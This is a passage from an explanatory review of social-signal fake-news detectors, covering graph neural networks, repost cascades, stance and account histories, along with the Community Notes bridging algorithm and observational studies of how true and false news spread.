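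Voting can also correct a classifier that uses text. Wu and colleagues first had a language model estimate from the wording whether each article was real, then averaged these estimates over the graph, giving known labels full weight. The language model gave a 0.60 probability of being real to a hoax reporting that Donald Trump had died that morning. The hoax's strongest link was to an article already labelled fake, and after one round of averaging it scored higher for "fake" than for "real". The only user information this method needs is ID numbers. With 16 labelled articles, it was 85% accurate on PolitiFact but 61% on GossipCop, where guessing would have scored 50%.

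### How a graph neural network combines neighbours

A graph neural network (GNN) starts with a list of numbers for each node in a network. For an article, these numbers usually come from its text. The GNN then updates each node's numbers using those of its neighbours, a process called message passing. Wu and Hooi write the general rule in two steps, where h_p is the list for article p and k counts the rounds:

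- m_p^(k) = AGGREGATE(the lists h_u^(k−1) of all neighbours u of p)
- h_p^(k) = COMBINE(h_p^(k−1), m_p^(k))

The first step pools the neighbours' numbers, for example by averaging them. The second mixes the result with the article's own numbers. After two rounds, each article's list of numbers contains information from articles two links away.

One common version, the graph convolutional network, does both steps at once. Bian, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Rumor Detection on Social Media with Bi-Directional Graph Convolutional Networks*, give its rule as

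H_k = σ(Â H_(k−1) W_(k−1))

H has one row of numbers per node. Â holds the link weights, adjusted for popularity as above, and includes a link from each node to itself. W is a matrix of weights that training adjusts, and σ is a simple function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

For example, suppose each of the three articles starts with one number for how sensational its wording is, which is 1 for article 1 and 0 for the others. Â links article 3 to article 1 with weight 0.41, to article 2 with 0.29 and to itself with 0.50. If W is 1, article 3's new number is (0.41 × 1) + (0.29 × 0) + (0.50 × 0) = 0.41. Article 3's wording is bland, but its number rises from 0 because it shares an audience with the sensational article 1. A final layer turns such numbers into a probability that the article is false.

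This network uses the labels during training to find values of W that give the right answers, whereas the weighted vote passes labels along the links. The network can therefore judge an article whose neighbours are all unlabelled, if the patterns it learned still hold.

### Using the tree of reposts

A cascade model applies the same kind of update to the reposts of a single story. Monti, Frasca and colleagues (2019) built one for Twitter in *Fake News Detection on Social Media using Geometric Deep Learning*. They took 1,084 claims that fact-checkers had rated, found articles that made or denied each claim, and collected 158,951 cascades of tweets linking to those articles. Because the labels applied to individual stories, this is a better test than one that labels whole pages.

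Monti and colleagues had to estimate the path of each story. They linked each retweet to the latest earlier tweet of the story by someone the retweeter followed. If there was none, they linked it to the most-followed account that had already tweeted the story. The resulting tree is therefore partly a guess. The model also used the follower links and each account's profile, age, activity and number of followers.

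They measured success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model rates a random false story as more suspicious than a random true one. Guessing gives 0.5. Using all the cascades for an article over 24 hours, the model reached 0.93. Using only one cascade, it reached 0.88, in a test limited to the 5,976 cascades with at least six tweets, about 4% of the total.

Bian and colleagues pass information through the tree in both directions. One network sends it down from each post to the replies and reposts below it, to follow what they call propagation. A second sends it up from the replies towards the original post, to capture how widely the story spreads. If B replies to the original post and C replies to B, C's words affect the numbers for the original post after two rounds of the upward network. The model also attaches the original post's features to every node,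 then averages over the whole tree and predicts a label.

Cascade models are based on the idea that false stories spread in a distinctive shape, but a good score doesn't prove that they do, because the models also use other information. The nodes in Bian and colleagues' model contain word counts from the posts, so the model can learn from the language of the replies as well as their arrangement. Monti and colleagues found that two groups of features, user profiles and "network and spreading", were enough for an AUC of nearly 0.90. But the second group includes follower counts and follower links, which describe the accounts rather than the shape of the spread.

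Dou, Shu and colleagues (2021) made a cleaner comparison in *User Preference-aware Fake News Detection* by removing every link from the repost tree while keeping the information about the accounts. Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 81.6% on PolitiFact and from 95.5% to 93.9% on GossipCop. The tree therefore helped, but most of the accuracy remained without it. The PolitiFact test had only about 220 articles, so the drop there is about nine articles.

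### Adding account histories and news sources

Dou and colleagues built their system, UPFD, mainly to use what people posted in the past. The idea is that people share stories that fit their existing views, so a sharer's earlier tweets help predict what kind of story they are sharing now. This is homophily again, but based on similar interests instead of shared articles. The system can still treat two accounts as similar if they tweet about the same things, even if they have never shared the same article.

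The researchers downloaded up to 200 recent tweets from each account that had shared an article, nearly 20 million in all. A language model turned each tweet into an embedding, and the average of these embeddings represented the account in the repost tree. A GNN then combined the accounts' embeddings, and the system added an embedding of the article's text before judging whether the article was fake. The system was right on 84.6% of PolitiFact articles and 97.2% of GossipCop articles, in samples where half the articles were fake. When the researchers replaced the tweets with profile details such as follower counts, accuracy was 77.4% on PolitiFact and 92.2% on GossipCop.

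These histories may have given the system an unfair advantage. Dou and colleagues collected each account's latest tweets at the time of their study, but the articles came from a dataset first published in 2018. Many of the tweets were therefore probably written after the account shared the article, so a detector judging a new story would not have them.

*FANG* (Factual News Graph), by Nguyen, Sugiyama and colleagues (2020), adds news outlets, placing them in one graph with articles and users. The graph records which outlet published each article, which outlets link to each other from their homepages, which users follow each other, and how each user responded to an article. Training pushes closely connected users or outlets towards similar embeddings. This builds in an assumption of homophily among outlets as well as readers.

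FANG reached an AUC of 0.75 on 1,054 articles that Snopes or PolitiFact had checked. Its embeddings of outlets also helped to separate those with good records for accuracy from those with bad ones, because reputable outlets often link to one another. But the model could not identify outlets with mixed records, such as the *New York Post*, that had many links to and from reputable ones.

Other systems combine even more networks. The survey *Fake News Detection Through Graph-based Neural Networks* (2023) describes PSIN, which runs three in parallel: one for the repost tree, one for follower links and one for who wrote which post.

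### Learning from what people reply

FANG also uses the stance of each response. A classifier sorts responses into four kinds: support in a neutral tone, support in a negative tone, denial, and "report", which means repeating the headline without comment. A second network then processes the responses in chronological order. This assumes that responses are informative, either because some people know the facts or because false stories provoke a typical reaction.

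Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a false story about a Virginia politician's plan for school bathrooms. In the first three hours it drew 38 posts, of which about 30 just repeated the headline and one denied the story. Around five of the next 52 posts were denials. A true story about American gun deaths drew no denials, and about half the responses supported it. The contrast fits the assumption, but it depends on a few posts. Articles in the dataset averaged 72 responses, of which only five were denials.

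*Detecting Fake News with Weak Social Supervision* (2019) describes another system, dEFEND, which compares each sentence of an article with each comment and gives more weight to pairs that help identify fake news. One false article claimed that 2,500 Iranians, including relatives of officials, had received citizenship. If a comment disputes that figure, the system can highlight the comment and the sentence together, which gives a reader something specific to check. dEFEND performed worse when the researchers removed the comments.

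Useful comments are rare, however. In *Ahead of the Spread*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) filtered the comments in three datasets to find those that interpreted or tried to verify the story. Only 3.8% of comments passed in the PolitiFact dataset, 2.3% in GossipCop and 5.6% in a dataset from the Chinese platform Weibo.

Their own system, AVOID, classifies articles without waiting for comments. When a text classifier has low confidence about an article, AVOID uses language-model agents to simulate how users would respond. Most agents play ordinary users, with personas drawn from real comments in the training data, and can like, forward or comment. A few play influential users, who can also look up facts and post warnings. The system then classifies the article using its text and the simulated spread. Gu and colleagues report that AVOID outperformed the detectors they compared it with.

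The simulation makes a verdict possible before anyone has reacted, but it does not produce a social signal in the usual sense because no real person has done anything. It can bring out information already in the language model about a topic, or what people said about similar stories. If an agent looks up a fact, the system is partly an evidence-based checker.

### Timing and access to data

All the other detectors have to wait for real people to react to a post. Monti and colleagues measured how long this takes by cutting off the cascades after different periods and training a new model for each. With all the cascades for an article, AUC passed 0.90 after about two hours and levelled off after about 15 hours. It rose most in the first hour, when the reposts started to add information to the original tweets. By then a popular story may already have reached many people.

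Timing also matters for FANG, whose AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.72 without the times of the responses. The model weights each response, and those in the first 12 hours received 68% of the weight for fake articles, compared with 48% for real ones. This suggests that early responses are the most useful for catching false stories, though Nguyen and colleagues got these percentages from the model's weights, not by running it after only 12 hours.

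| Detector | Records it needs | When it can start | Effect of losing access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes (Tacchini and colleagues) | IDs of the accounts that liked each post | After a few likes, some from accounts with a record | Cannot run if the platform hides who liked a post |
| Shared audience (Wu and Hooi) | IDs of the accounts that shared each article | Once accounts with at least three shares have passed it on | Loses links between articles |
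| Repost tree (Monti and colleagues) | Reposts with their times, follower links, profiles | After an hour or two | Builds a tree with the wrong shape |
| Account histories (Dou and colleagues) | Old tweets from every sharer, plus the repost tree | After the first shares by accounts with public tweets | Has to guess the missing histories |
| Outlets and stance (Nguyen and colleagues) | Text and times of responses, follower links, outlets' websites | After the first responses | Keeps the outlets but loses the audience |

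When Della Vedova and colleagues built their chatbot, Facebook already restricted the like-based method by letting them retrieve the names of likers only for posts by public pages. They could not get the names for posts on personal profiles, even posts that anyone could see.

Deleted accounts can make a repost tree look shallower than it was. Suppose B retweets a story from A, and C retweets it after seeing it from B. The tree is A → B → C, with a depth of two. If B's account disappears and C does not follow A, the usual rule attaches C to the earlier account with the most followers, which may well be A. If so, the depth falls to one, and nothing in the tree the model receives shows that an account is missing.

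Dou and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping deleted and suspended accounts in the tree. Since they could no longer download those accounts' tweets, they filled the gaps with random tweets from other people who had shared the same article. This preserves the tree's shape, but it gives the missing accounts other people's histories and makes the people who shared an article look more alike than they were. Platforms may suspend accounts because they spread false stories, so the missing histories could be among the most informative.

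The damage gets worse as a dataset ages. *Nothing Stands Alone* (2022) reports that many of the Twitter accounts in FakeNewsNet were no longer accessible, so it uses the data that Dou and colleagues had saved, presumably including the substitute tweets. Studies that use the same saved copy are easy to compare, but they can't show how well a detector works on what people share now.

A platform that runs a detector on its own records avoids most of these problems, but outside researchers and fact-checkers still face them. Without the same records, they would also struggle to check a platform's claims about its detector.

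## How Community Notes uses ratings to choose corrections

Community Notes also relies on who reacts to what, but the reactions are to a proposed correction instead of the post itself. On X, volunteers called contributors write short notes about posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate those notes. An algorithm then selects the notes that contributors who usually disagree both approve of, and X shows those notes to everyone. Researchers call this a bridging algorithm. Unlike a social-signal detector, it does not learn from posts that someone has labelled true or false.

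### From draft to display

New contributors start by rating other people's notes. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), they can write their own only after their "rating impact" reaches 5. This score rises when a contributor's rating matches the status a note eventually gets, and falls when it doesn't. Since late 2025, programs have also been able to draft notes, but R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that people rate these drafts the same way as other notes.

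Raters rate a note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". A new note has the status "needs more ratings", and only contributors can see it. If it reaches "helpful" status, X shows it to everyone directly below the post, but it can lose that status as more ratings arrive. X says on its help page that its staff cannot edit notes, and that it takes no action against a post with a note unless the post breaks X's rules.

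Twitter, as X was then called, launched Community Notes in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. An early version used a simpler rule, displaying a note if at least 84% of its raters found it helpful. Contributors tended to approve notes from their own political side, so a large enough group could get its notes displayed without convincing anyone else. Twitter switched to the bridging algorithm on 28 February 2022. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares the periods before and after the switch.

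### Separating helpfulness from viewpoint

A team at Twitter described the new algorithm that year. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, predict the rating that user u will give note n as

r̂_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

where

- μ is the overall mean, which reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful
- i_u is the rater term, which is higher for lenient raters
- i_n is the note term, which measures how helpful people find the note after allowing for viewpoint and leniency
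- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, each a single number that can be positive or negative.

The product f_u × f_n raises the predicted rating when the rater and note are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. Only the note term counts towards the note's status. In the 2022 version, a note with a term of at least 0.40 was "helpful", one at −0.08 or below was "not helpful", and anything in between needed more ratings.

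Nobody tells the software what a rater's politics are. It converts the ratings to numbers (1 for helpful, 0 for not helpful) and adjusts all the terms together until the predictions come close to the ratings people gave. Raters who approve the same notes end up with similar viewpoints. More precisely, the software looks for the values that minimise

Σ (r_un − r̂_un)² + 0.15 (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03 (f_u² + f_n²)

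The first part is the prediction error. The rest is regularisation, a penalty on large values that prevents a few ratings from moving the estimates too much. The penalty is five times heavier on the note term than on viewpoints, so the model attributes as much approval as possible to viewpoint.

The software runs this calculation twice. It starts with notes that have at least five ratings and raters who have made at least ten, and gives each note a provisional status. It then drops raters whose early ratings matched the provisional status less than 66% of the time, along with authors whose notes did badly, and repeats the calculation. In the 2022 data, these filters removed roughly half the raters. They presumably exclude many careless or hostile raters, but could also exclude people who often disagree with the majority for good reasons.

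### Why 90% approval may not be enough

Suppose that the overall mean is 0.5, all rater terms are 0, and a note has 100 raters, 90 with a viewpoint of +1 and ten with a viewpoint of −1. The 90 all call the note helpful and the ten all call it unhelpful. Leaving out the penalties, the model fits these ratings exactly if

- 0.5 + i_n + f_n = 1 (the 90 raters)
- 0.5 + i_n − f_n = 0 (the ten raters)

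Adding the two equations gives 1 + 2i_n = 1, so the note term is 0 and the note's viewpoint is 0.5. Viewpoint therefore explains the whole pattern in the model, and X keeps the note hidden even though 90% of raters called it helpful. If the ten also call the note helpful, the second equation also equals 1. The note term is then 0.5, and X displays the note.

In this simplified case, the note term equals the average of the two sides' approval rates minus 0.5, however many raters each side has.

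| Helpful ratings from the 90 at +1 | Helpful ratings from the ten at −1 | Overall approval | Note term | Reaches 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 90% | 0 | No |
| 81 | 9 | 90% | 0.40 | Yes |
| 90 | 7 | 97% | 0.35 | No |
| 90 | 10 | 100% | 0.50 | Yes |

The old 84% rule would have displayed all four notes. A count of likes would rank the first two equally, since each has 90 approvals, but the bridging algorithm displays only the one whose critics come from both sides. If another 900 people at +1 approved the first note, its approval would rise to 99%, but its note term would still be 0. This resistance to one-sided voting has a drawback. As the third row shows, three people out of 100 can keep a note hidden if they belong to the smaller side. In simulations from *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), a small fraction of bad raters could suppress helpful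 notes in this way.

The penalties matter most when only one side has rated a note. Suppose the 90 raters at +1 approve it and nobody at −1 has seen it. Any pair of values with i_n + f_n = 0.5 would then fit the ratings. Because the penalty on the note term is five times heavier, the solution with the smallest total penalty makes the note's viewpoint five times as large as its note term, with f_n at about 0.42 and i_n at about 0.08. The note therefore stays hidden until people on the other side approve it too.

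Community Notes and the like-based detector that Tacchini and colleagues built both give each account a number. In the detector, a like from an account with a history of liking hoaxes counted as evidence that the post was a hoax, whereas in Community Notes, approval from accounts on either side can help a note.

### Rules that X has added

X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can study how the system has changed. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) describes a pipeline that now includes separate models for some topics and groups of users. X also requires a note's viewpoint score to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so the 90-to-10 note in the example would fail that requirement too.

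The note term still seems to explain most decisions. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic model on 1.57 million notes and found that its note terms almost perfectly separated the notes X had rated helpful from those it had rated not helpful (AUC 0.993). The terms were less accurate at separating helpful notes from all the others, including those that needed more ratings (AUC 0.880).

X has also added rules for unstable and unpopular notes. Since March 2025, it has waited 30 minutes after a note qualifies to display it, so that it can collect more ratings. The wait can last up to 180 minutes if a second model predicts that the note will lose its "helpful" status. X also rejects a note that both sides dislike, even if its note term is not low enough for rejection on its own. This rule applies when at least three raters on each side have rated the note, each side's average helpfulness is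 at most 0.4, and the mean of the two averages is at most 0.3.

### What the model assumes

The model represents each person's viewpoint with a single number, so it can miss disagreements that don't fall along that one line. For example, two raters on the political left may differ sharply over whether to trust health agencies. If both approve a note about vaccines, they agree despite that difference, yet the model may place them on the same side and give the note little credit.

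Wojcik and colleagues found in 2022 that adding a second viewpoint number barely improved the predictions. Andreou and Sirivianos had far more data, with 212.9 million ratings in their main analysis, and found that a second number did help. In a test on a later release of the data, it reduced the typical error from 0.309 to 0.290 on ratings withheld from the model, while adding a third number made almost no difference. They interpret the first number as left–right politics and the second as trust in institutions, mainly because notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine have the most extreme average values on the second. Their interpretation of the second number is less certain than the finding that a second line of disagreement exists.

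X seldom displays notes that divide people along this second line. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divided raters politically, X displayed 71.5% of those least divisive on the second line but only 11.7% of the most divisive. Adding a second number would not be enough to get more of these divisive notes displayed, because they also had low note terms in the two-number model. X would also have to change the rule. It could require agreement along both lines, which would be stricter than the present rule, or along either one, which would be looser.

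The model also needs a viewpoint to treat as neutral, and ratings alone cannot determine which one it should be. Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?*, prove this by showing that one set of ratings fits many different sets of note terms. Take the 90-to-10 note again and subtract 1 from every rater's viewpoint, so that the majority is at 0 and the minority at −2. Then raise the note term from 0 to 0.5 and leave the note's viewpoint at 0.5. The predictions are the same as before:

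- 0.5 + 0.5 + (0 × 0.5) = 1 (the 90 raters)
- 0.5 + 0.5 + (−2 × 0.5) = 0 (the ten raters)

Nobody has changed a rating, but the note term is now above the 0.40 threshold because the model treats the majority's viewpoint as neutral. (The separate limit on a note's viewpoint would still block this note.)

The penalties determine which version the software chooses. Gamba and colleagues show that, under simplifying conditions, the penalties shift the neutral point part of the way towards the average rater. If most raters lean one way, this raises the scores of notes that lean the same way. A heavier penalty on note terms makes the shift smaller, so the five-to-one ratio in Community Notes should reduce it. The size of the shift on X is unknown because Gamba and colleagues used simulated ratings and left out X's filters.

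The average rater may also be quite unlike the average user of X. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that a small minority of contributors, who are considerably more polarised than the rest, cast a disproportionate share of the ratings.

### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

Supporters of bridging argue that people are more likely to accept a correction if their own side also finds it helpful. Wojcik and colleagues tested this in a survey of 7,387 Twitter users in December 2021. People who saw a note chosen by the bridging algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. Republicans rated the bridging notes about ten percentage points more helpful than the comparison notes, and Democrats rated them about three points more helpful.

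The 41% figure may be somewhat too high, because the team used this survey to choose among several algorithms. In a new survey in April 2022, notes selected by the chosen algorithm reduced agreement by about 26%. Both surveys measured whether notes changed people's minds, which a persuasive but incorrect note could also do.

In *The trust consensus paradox*, ISD, a research organisation that studies disinformation and extremism, found that people across the political spectrum appear to trust Community Notes widely. ISD attributes this trust to the open process and the explanations that notes give.

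The evidence that bridging improved the notes themselves is weaker. Bertani and colleagues asked ten outside evaluators to judge 160 notes, half from before the 2022 change and half from after. The later notes had a higher average score (28.8 versus 15.5), but the difference was not statistically significant. Contributors were also less clearly divided into two camps after the change, although a larger share of their interactions was negative. Other changes on the platform could explain some of these differences.

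Critics object that agreement is an unreliable test of whether a note is true. Both sides may approve a note that repeats a false belief they share, and a true note stays hidden if one side rejects it. The 90-to-10 pattern could come from an accurate note that embarrasses the ten people who rejected it, or from a slanted note whose faults only those ten were willing to point out. An algorithm that uses only the ratings must treat both notes the same way.

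Requiring support from across political divides should keep more notes from being displayed on divisive subjects. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) analysed 1.9 million notes and compared the algorithm's estimates of raters' viewpoints with separate measures of ideology in 13 countries. They found that the algorithm identifies the main political divides and selects notes with support across them. For the same reason, they argue, it leaves too much polarising content without a displayed note, including content about recent elections in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Andreou and Sirivianos similarly found that X displayed 27.2% of notes about scams but only 6.7% of notes about immigration and 6.3% of notes about Israel and Gaza.

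These rates do not show how many of the hidden notes were accurate, since people may write worse notes about subjects that make them angry. A 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, looked only at accurate notes. *Community Notes* (2025) recounts the report's finding that 74% of accurate notes correcting election misinformation did not get enough agreement to be displayed. But most notes on any subject stay hidden, and X displayed only about 11% of all notes in Andreou and Sirivianos's data. To measure the effect of divisiveness, researchers would need to compare accurate notes on divisive subjects with equally accurate notes on other subjects.

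The same paper cites research suggesting that notes with "helpful" status tend to be accurate, at least in some domains. A displayed note is therefore some evidence that the post is misleading, but the absence of a note is very weak evidence either way.

Gamba and colleagues suggest giving the algorithm information beyond the ratings, such as a set of notes that experts have judged or a record of whether each note cites sources. Expert judgements would determine which viewpoint the model treats as neutral. But X would have to choose the experts, and users who distrust those experts might trust the notes less.

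## Observational studies of how true and false posts spread

Social-signal detectors depend on people reacting differently to true and false posts. A benchmark can't show whether they do, because a difference between its true and false posts may come from how researchers collected them. Observational studies follow many more posts on real platforms. They find differences, but most are too small to help much in judging a single post, and some reverse depending on what the researchers count as false.

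### The 2018 Twitter study

The claim that falsehood travels faster than truth on social media rests largely on Vosoughi, Roy and Aral's *The spread of true and false news online* (2018). They started with rumours that six fact-checking organisations had investigated between 2006 and 2017. To find the rumours on Twitter, they searched for English replies that linked to one of the six sites, looked up the tweet each reply was answering, and collected its retweets. This gave them about 126,000 cascades involving some 3 million people.

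They measured each cascade's size (the number of users), depth, maximum breadth and structural virality, which is the average number of steps between any two users in the retweet tree. Structural virality is close to 2 for a large broadcast, in which everyone retweets the original, and higher when the story passes from person to person.

False stories outperformed true ones on every measure of spread. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted, even after adjusting for the original poster's follower count, activity, account age and verification status. Bots did not explain the gap, and neither did popular accounts, since the people who spread false stories had fewer followers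 on average.

Many of these figures describe the extremes, but a detector has to classify any post it is given. The paper's Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistics (D), which measure the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, are more useful for that. For cascade size, D is 0.131. This means that at the cut-off where the two groups differ most, the percentage of false cascades that exceed it is 13.1 points higher than the percentage of true cascades that do. If half the cascades are false, a detector that uses only that cut-off will have an accuracy of (1 + D)/2.

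| Measure | D | Best accuracy from one cut-off (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.139 | 57.0% |
| Maximum breadth | 0.139 | 57.0% |
| Size | 0.131 | 56.6% |
| Followers of the people involved | 0.104 | 55.2% |
| Structural virality | 0.066 | 53.3% |

The follower figure comes from the main sample, and the others come from a second sample of 13,240 cascades that the researchers collected as a check. A detector that combines several measures could do better than any single measure in the table. The novelty of a rumour, compared with what a user had seen in the previous 60 days, separated the groups much better (D = 0.457 on one measure), but novelty is measured from the words of the tweets, not from users' reactions to them.

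Studies from Chile and China found similar patterns. *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023) found that false content on Twitter in Chile took two hours to engage 3,000 users, while true content took six. *Anger makes fake news viral online* (2020) found that fake news on the Chinese platform Weibo had higher structural virality than true news. The D for that difference was 0.159, which would give a best accuracy of 58% in telling the two apart by structural virality alone.

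The evidence on total engagement is less consistent. Vosoughi and colleagues mention an earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook, in which true rumours got more shares than false ones but spread to about the same depth. They considered it inconclusive because it was smaller and ended before false news increased after 2013. But in their own data, true rumours were more likely than false ones to have over 1,000 cascades. A true story can therefore draw more total engagement than a false one by spreading through many small cascades.

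### When a difference in size looks like a difference in shape

Larger cascades tend to be deeper and broader. Suppose that cascades of ten people always have a depth of one and cascades of 100 people always have a depth of three, whether the story is true or false. If 90 of 100 true cascades are small and ten are large, their average depth is 1.2. If 60 of 100 false cascades are small and 40 are large, their average depth is 1.8. The false cascades are 50% deeper on average, even though true and false cascades of the same size are equally deep.

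*Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (Juul and Ugander, 2021) tested whether differences in size explained the differences in shape between true and false cascades in the 2018 data. When cascades of equal size were compared, the differences in shape almost disappeared. The method can detect differences in shape that size doesn't explain, since cascades of videos, pictures, news and petitions still differed in shape after matching.

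Juul, in *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, explains the result with models of disease. In a simple model of this kind, each post gets a random number of direct reposts, which follows a Poisson distribution with average R. A cascade of three posts can then be a chain, in which the second repost comes from the first, or a star, in which both come from the original. Their probabilities are

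- chain: Re^(−R) × Re^(−R) × e^(−R) = R²e^(−3R)
- star: (R²/2)e^(−R) × e^(−R) × e^(−R) = (R²/2)e^(−3R)

The chain is twice as likely as the star whatever the value of R. If false stories are more infectious, with an R of 0.6 against 0.3 for true ones, 8.9% of false cascades and 5.5% of true ones will have three posts. In both groups, two thirds of those will be chains, so the shape of a three-post cascade is no evidence of whether the story is true.

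*A Survey of Fake News* (2018) lists size, depth, breadth and structural virality as separate features for detectors. In the Twitter data, the last three seem to add very little once size is known. This result doesn't rule out detectors that also use the words of replies or the identities of accounts. It also doesn't cover the shape of the very largest false cascades, because there were no true cascades of the same size to compare them with.

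Ugander points out in Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?* that platform measures against long sharing chains or large hubs would slow true and false stories equally. He prefers measures that make people less likely to pass on a false story, such as prompts to think about accuracy.

The shapes of these cascades are also partly guesswork, because Twitter credits every retweet to the original poster. Vosoughi and colleagues assumed that people retweet only from accounts they follow. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, rebuilt 28,062 of the cascades under nine other sets of assumptions, which gave different weights to recent posts and to accounts with many followers. For cascades of about 100 people or more, the old and new trees shared less than a fifth of their links. Across every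 pair of methods, the distributions of depth, breadth and structural virality differed significantly in 90% of comparisons.

A false cascade reported as 19 steps deep might be much shallower under another reasonable assumption about who retweeted whom. The finding that false cascades are larger is more reliable, because counting the users in a cascade doesn't require such an assumption.

### Early visibility and the quality of news

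In *Friends as Sensors*, Angermaier, Lasser and colleagues (2026) tested whether false stories on X tended to reach well-connected accounts unusually early around the 2024 American election. If so, a platform could watch those accounts for warnings. The researchers relied on the friendship paradox. A person's friends have more friends, on average, than that person does, because popular people appear on many friend lists.

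The researchers sampled 9,741 ordinary English-speaking users. They then randomly picked 9,121 accounts that these users had retweeted, and called them sensors. Between June and October 2024, the average sensor's tweets got 56.7 million views in total, compared with 104,000 for the average ordinary user. The researchers rated the news links in both groups' tweets with scores from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists grade news sites from 0 to 100.

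When the same news link appeared in both samples, it reached the sensors a median of 70 minutes earlier, and they had it first in 67% of comparisons. Both samples contained equal numbers of links, so the sensors' heavier posting did not create the lead. But the lead was no larger for low-scoring outlets than for high-scoring ones. The correlation between score and lead was 0.001 among links to outlets scoring between 50 and 100, and 0.051 across all 4,789 pairs of links. Only about 12% of the pairs had scores below 50, and these came from few outlets, so the result is less certain for the lowest-scoring outlets.

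Being well connected made little difference to quality either, with a median score of 91.25 for sensors and 90 for ordinary users. A platform could still use sensors to find spreading stories early and send them to fact-checkers, but it would need another way to tell which are false.

Political leaning did predict quality. In the sensor sample, the middle half of scores for links to left-leaning outlets ran from 87.5 to 100, while for right-leaning outlets it ran from 20 to 69.5. A detector that learns from who shares what could learn this pattern and end up mostly recognising political leaning. A test that gives each outlet a single label would not reveal the resulting mistakes, as with the Facebook science and conspiracy pages.

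Original tweets with links to better-rated outlets got somewhat more views, which also ran against the 2018 finding. The correlations were 0.24 among sensors and 0.21 among ordinary users. However, Vosoughi and colleagues compared false rumours with true ones, whereas this comparison includes ordinary reporting by news organisations with large audiences.

### What X's recommender rewards

Engagement also depends on what the platform shows people. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) studied this using 40.3 million tweets about the 2024 election and the ranking code that X published in 2023. They labelled a tweet low-credibility if it linked to a site on a list of unreliable sources, and high-credibility if it linked to one on a list of mainstream news outlets. Only 2.2% of the tweets got either label.

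In Li and Gao's sample of 18,884 labelled original tweets, the average low-credibility tweet got about a third as many views as the average high-credibility one, despite what the paper's title suggests. Low-credibility tweets also drew proportionally fewer replies. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up an average of 33.0% of all replies, retweets and quotes for low-credibility tweets, compared with 46.4% for high-credibility ones.

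X's ranker predicts how likely a user is to react to a tweet in each of several ways, and then adds up the predictions with fixed weights. In the 2023 code, the main part of the score was

S = 13.5 × P(reply) + 1.0 × P(retweet) + 0.5 × P(like)

If a reply has a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1 and a like 0.5, a tweet with a 2% chance of a reply, a 5% chance of a retweet and a 20% chance of a like scores 0.27 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.42. A tweet with no chance of a reply gets the same score with a 12% chance of a retweet and a 60% chance of a like. Li and Gao use the term "engagement fungibility" to describe how enough quick reactions, such as retweets and likes, can make up for a lack of replies. They argue that this helps low-credibility tweets, which depend more on quick reactions.

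The researchers tested the idea in a simulation because outsiders can't change X's ranker. They trained a smaller copy of the ranker on the election tweets and replaced the weighted sum with a rule that holds a tweet back unless the ranker predicts enough replies and quotes. The low-credibility share of exposure fell by roughly 3% to 8% of its original value, depending on how strict the rule was. Changing only the weights usually widened the gap between the two groups. The simulation shows that one scoring rule would favour unreliable sources less than another, but not that X's ranker gives false posts an advantage over true ones. A field test on the platform could give different results.

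The pattern also did not hold when Li and Gao looked at individual claims. They had a language model judge the claims in 400 of the labelled tweets, and their rule held back the misleading ones slightly less than the others. They also looked at 851 tweets with Community Notes, nearly all of them marked as misleading in the notes. These tweets depended less on quick reactions than similar tweets without notes. Perhaps people argue with misleading tweets in the replies, though tweets that start arguments may also be more likely to attract a note. A low share of replies was weakly associated with unreliable sources but did not help identify false claims.

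### People who share a falsehood to refute it

Some engagement with false claims comes from people who reject them. In *Angry but Accurate*, Choi and Ferrara (2026) studied such people on Twitter during 2020 and 2021. They gathered 15,374 false claims about COVID-19, retrieved the 100 most relevant tweets for each, and used a language model to classify each tweet by whether it supported or opposed the claim. After they removed neutral and ambiguous tweets, 195,922 supported a false claim and 68,815 opposed one.

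About a quarter of the tweets that took a side agreed with the facts. This is only a rough guide to Twitter as a whole, because the search favoured tweets that resembled the claims and the model made errors (its average F1 score in testing was 0.81). But the share is large enough to cause problems for a detector that ignores what people write. In a co-engagement graph, someone who shares a false article with the comment "this is nonsense" creates the same link as someone who shares it and believes it.

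Tone doesn't reliably distinguish supporting tweets from opposing ones. Opposing tweets were slightly angrier, sadder and more disgusted, but in a random pair with one tweet from each side, the opposing tweet is angrier only about 55% of the time. The Weibo study links anger to the spread of fake news. Both findings could be true, because a false story may anger both the people who believe it and the people who correct it. A platform that demotes angry posts would therefore also demote many corrections.

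The accounts were also much alike. Opponents of false claims had slightly older accounts and more followers, while bot scores hardly differed. Choi and Ferrara trained several classifiers on 23 features of the accounts and tweets, including emotion, toxicity, length and number of followers. The best was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

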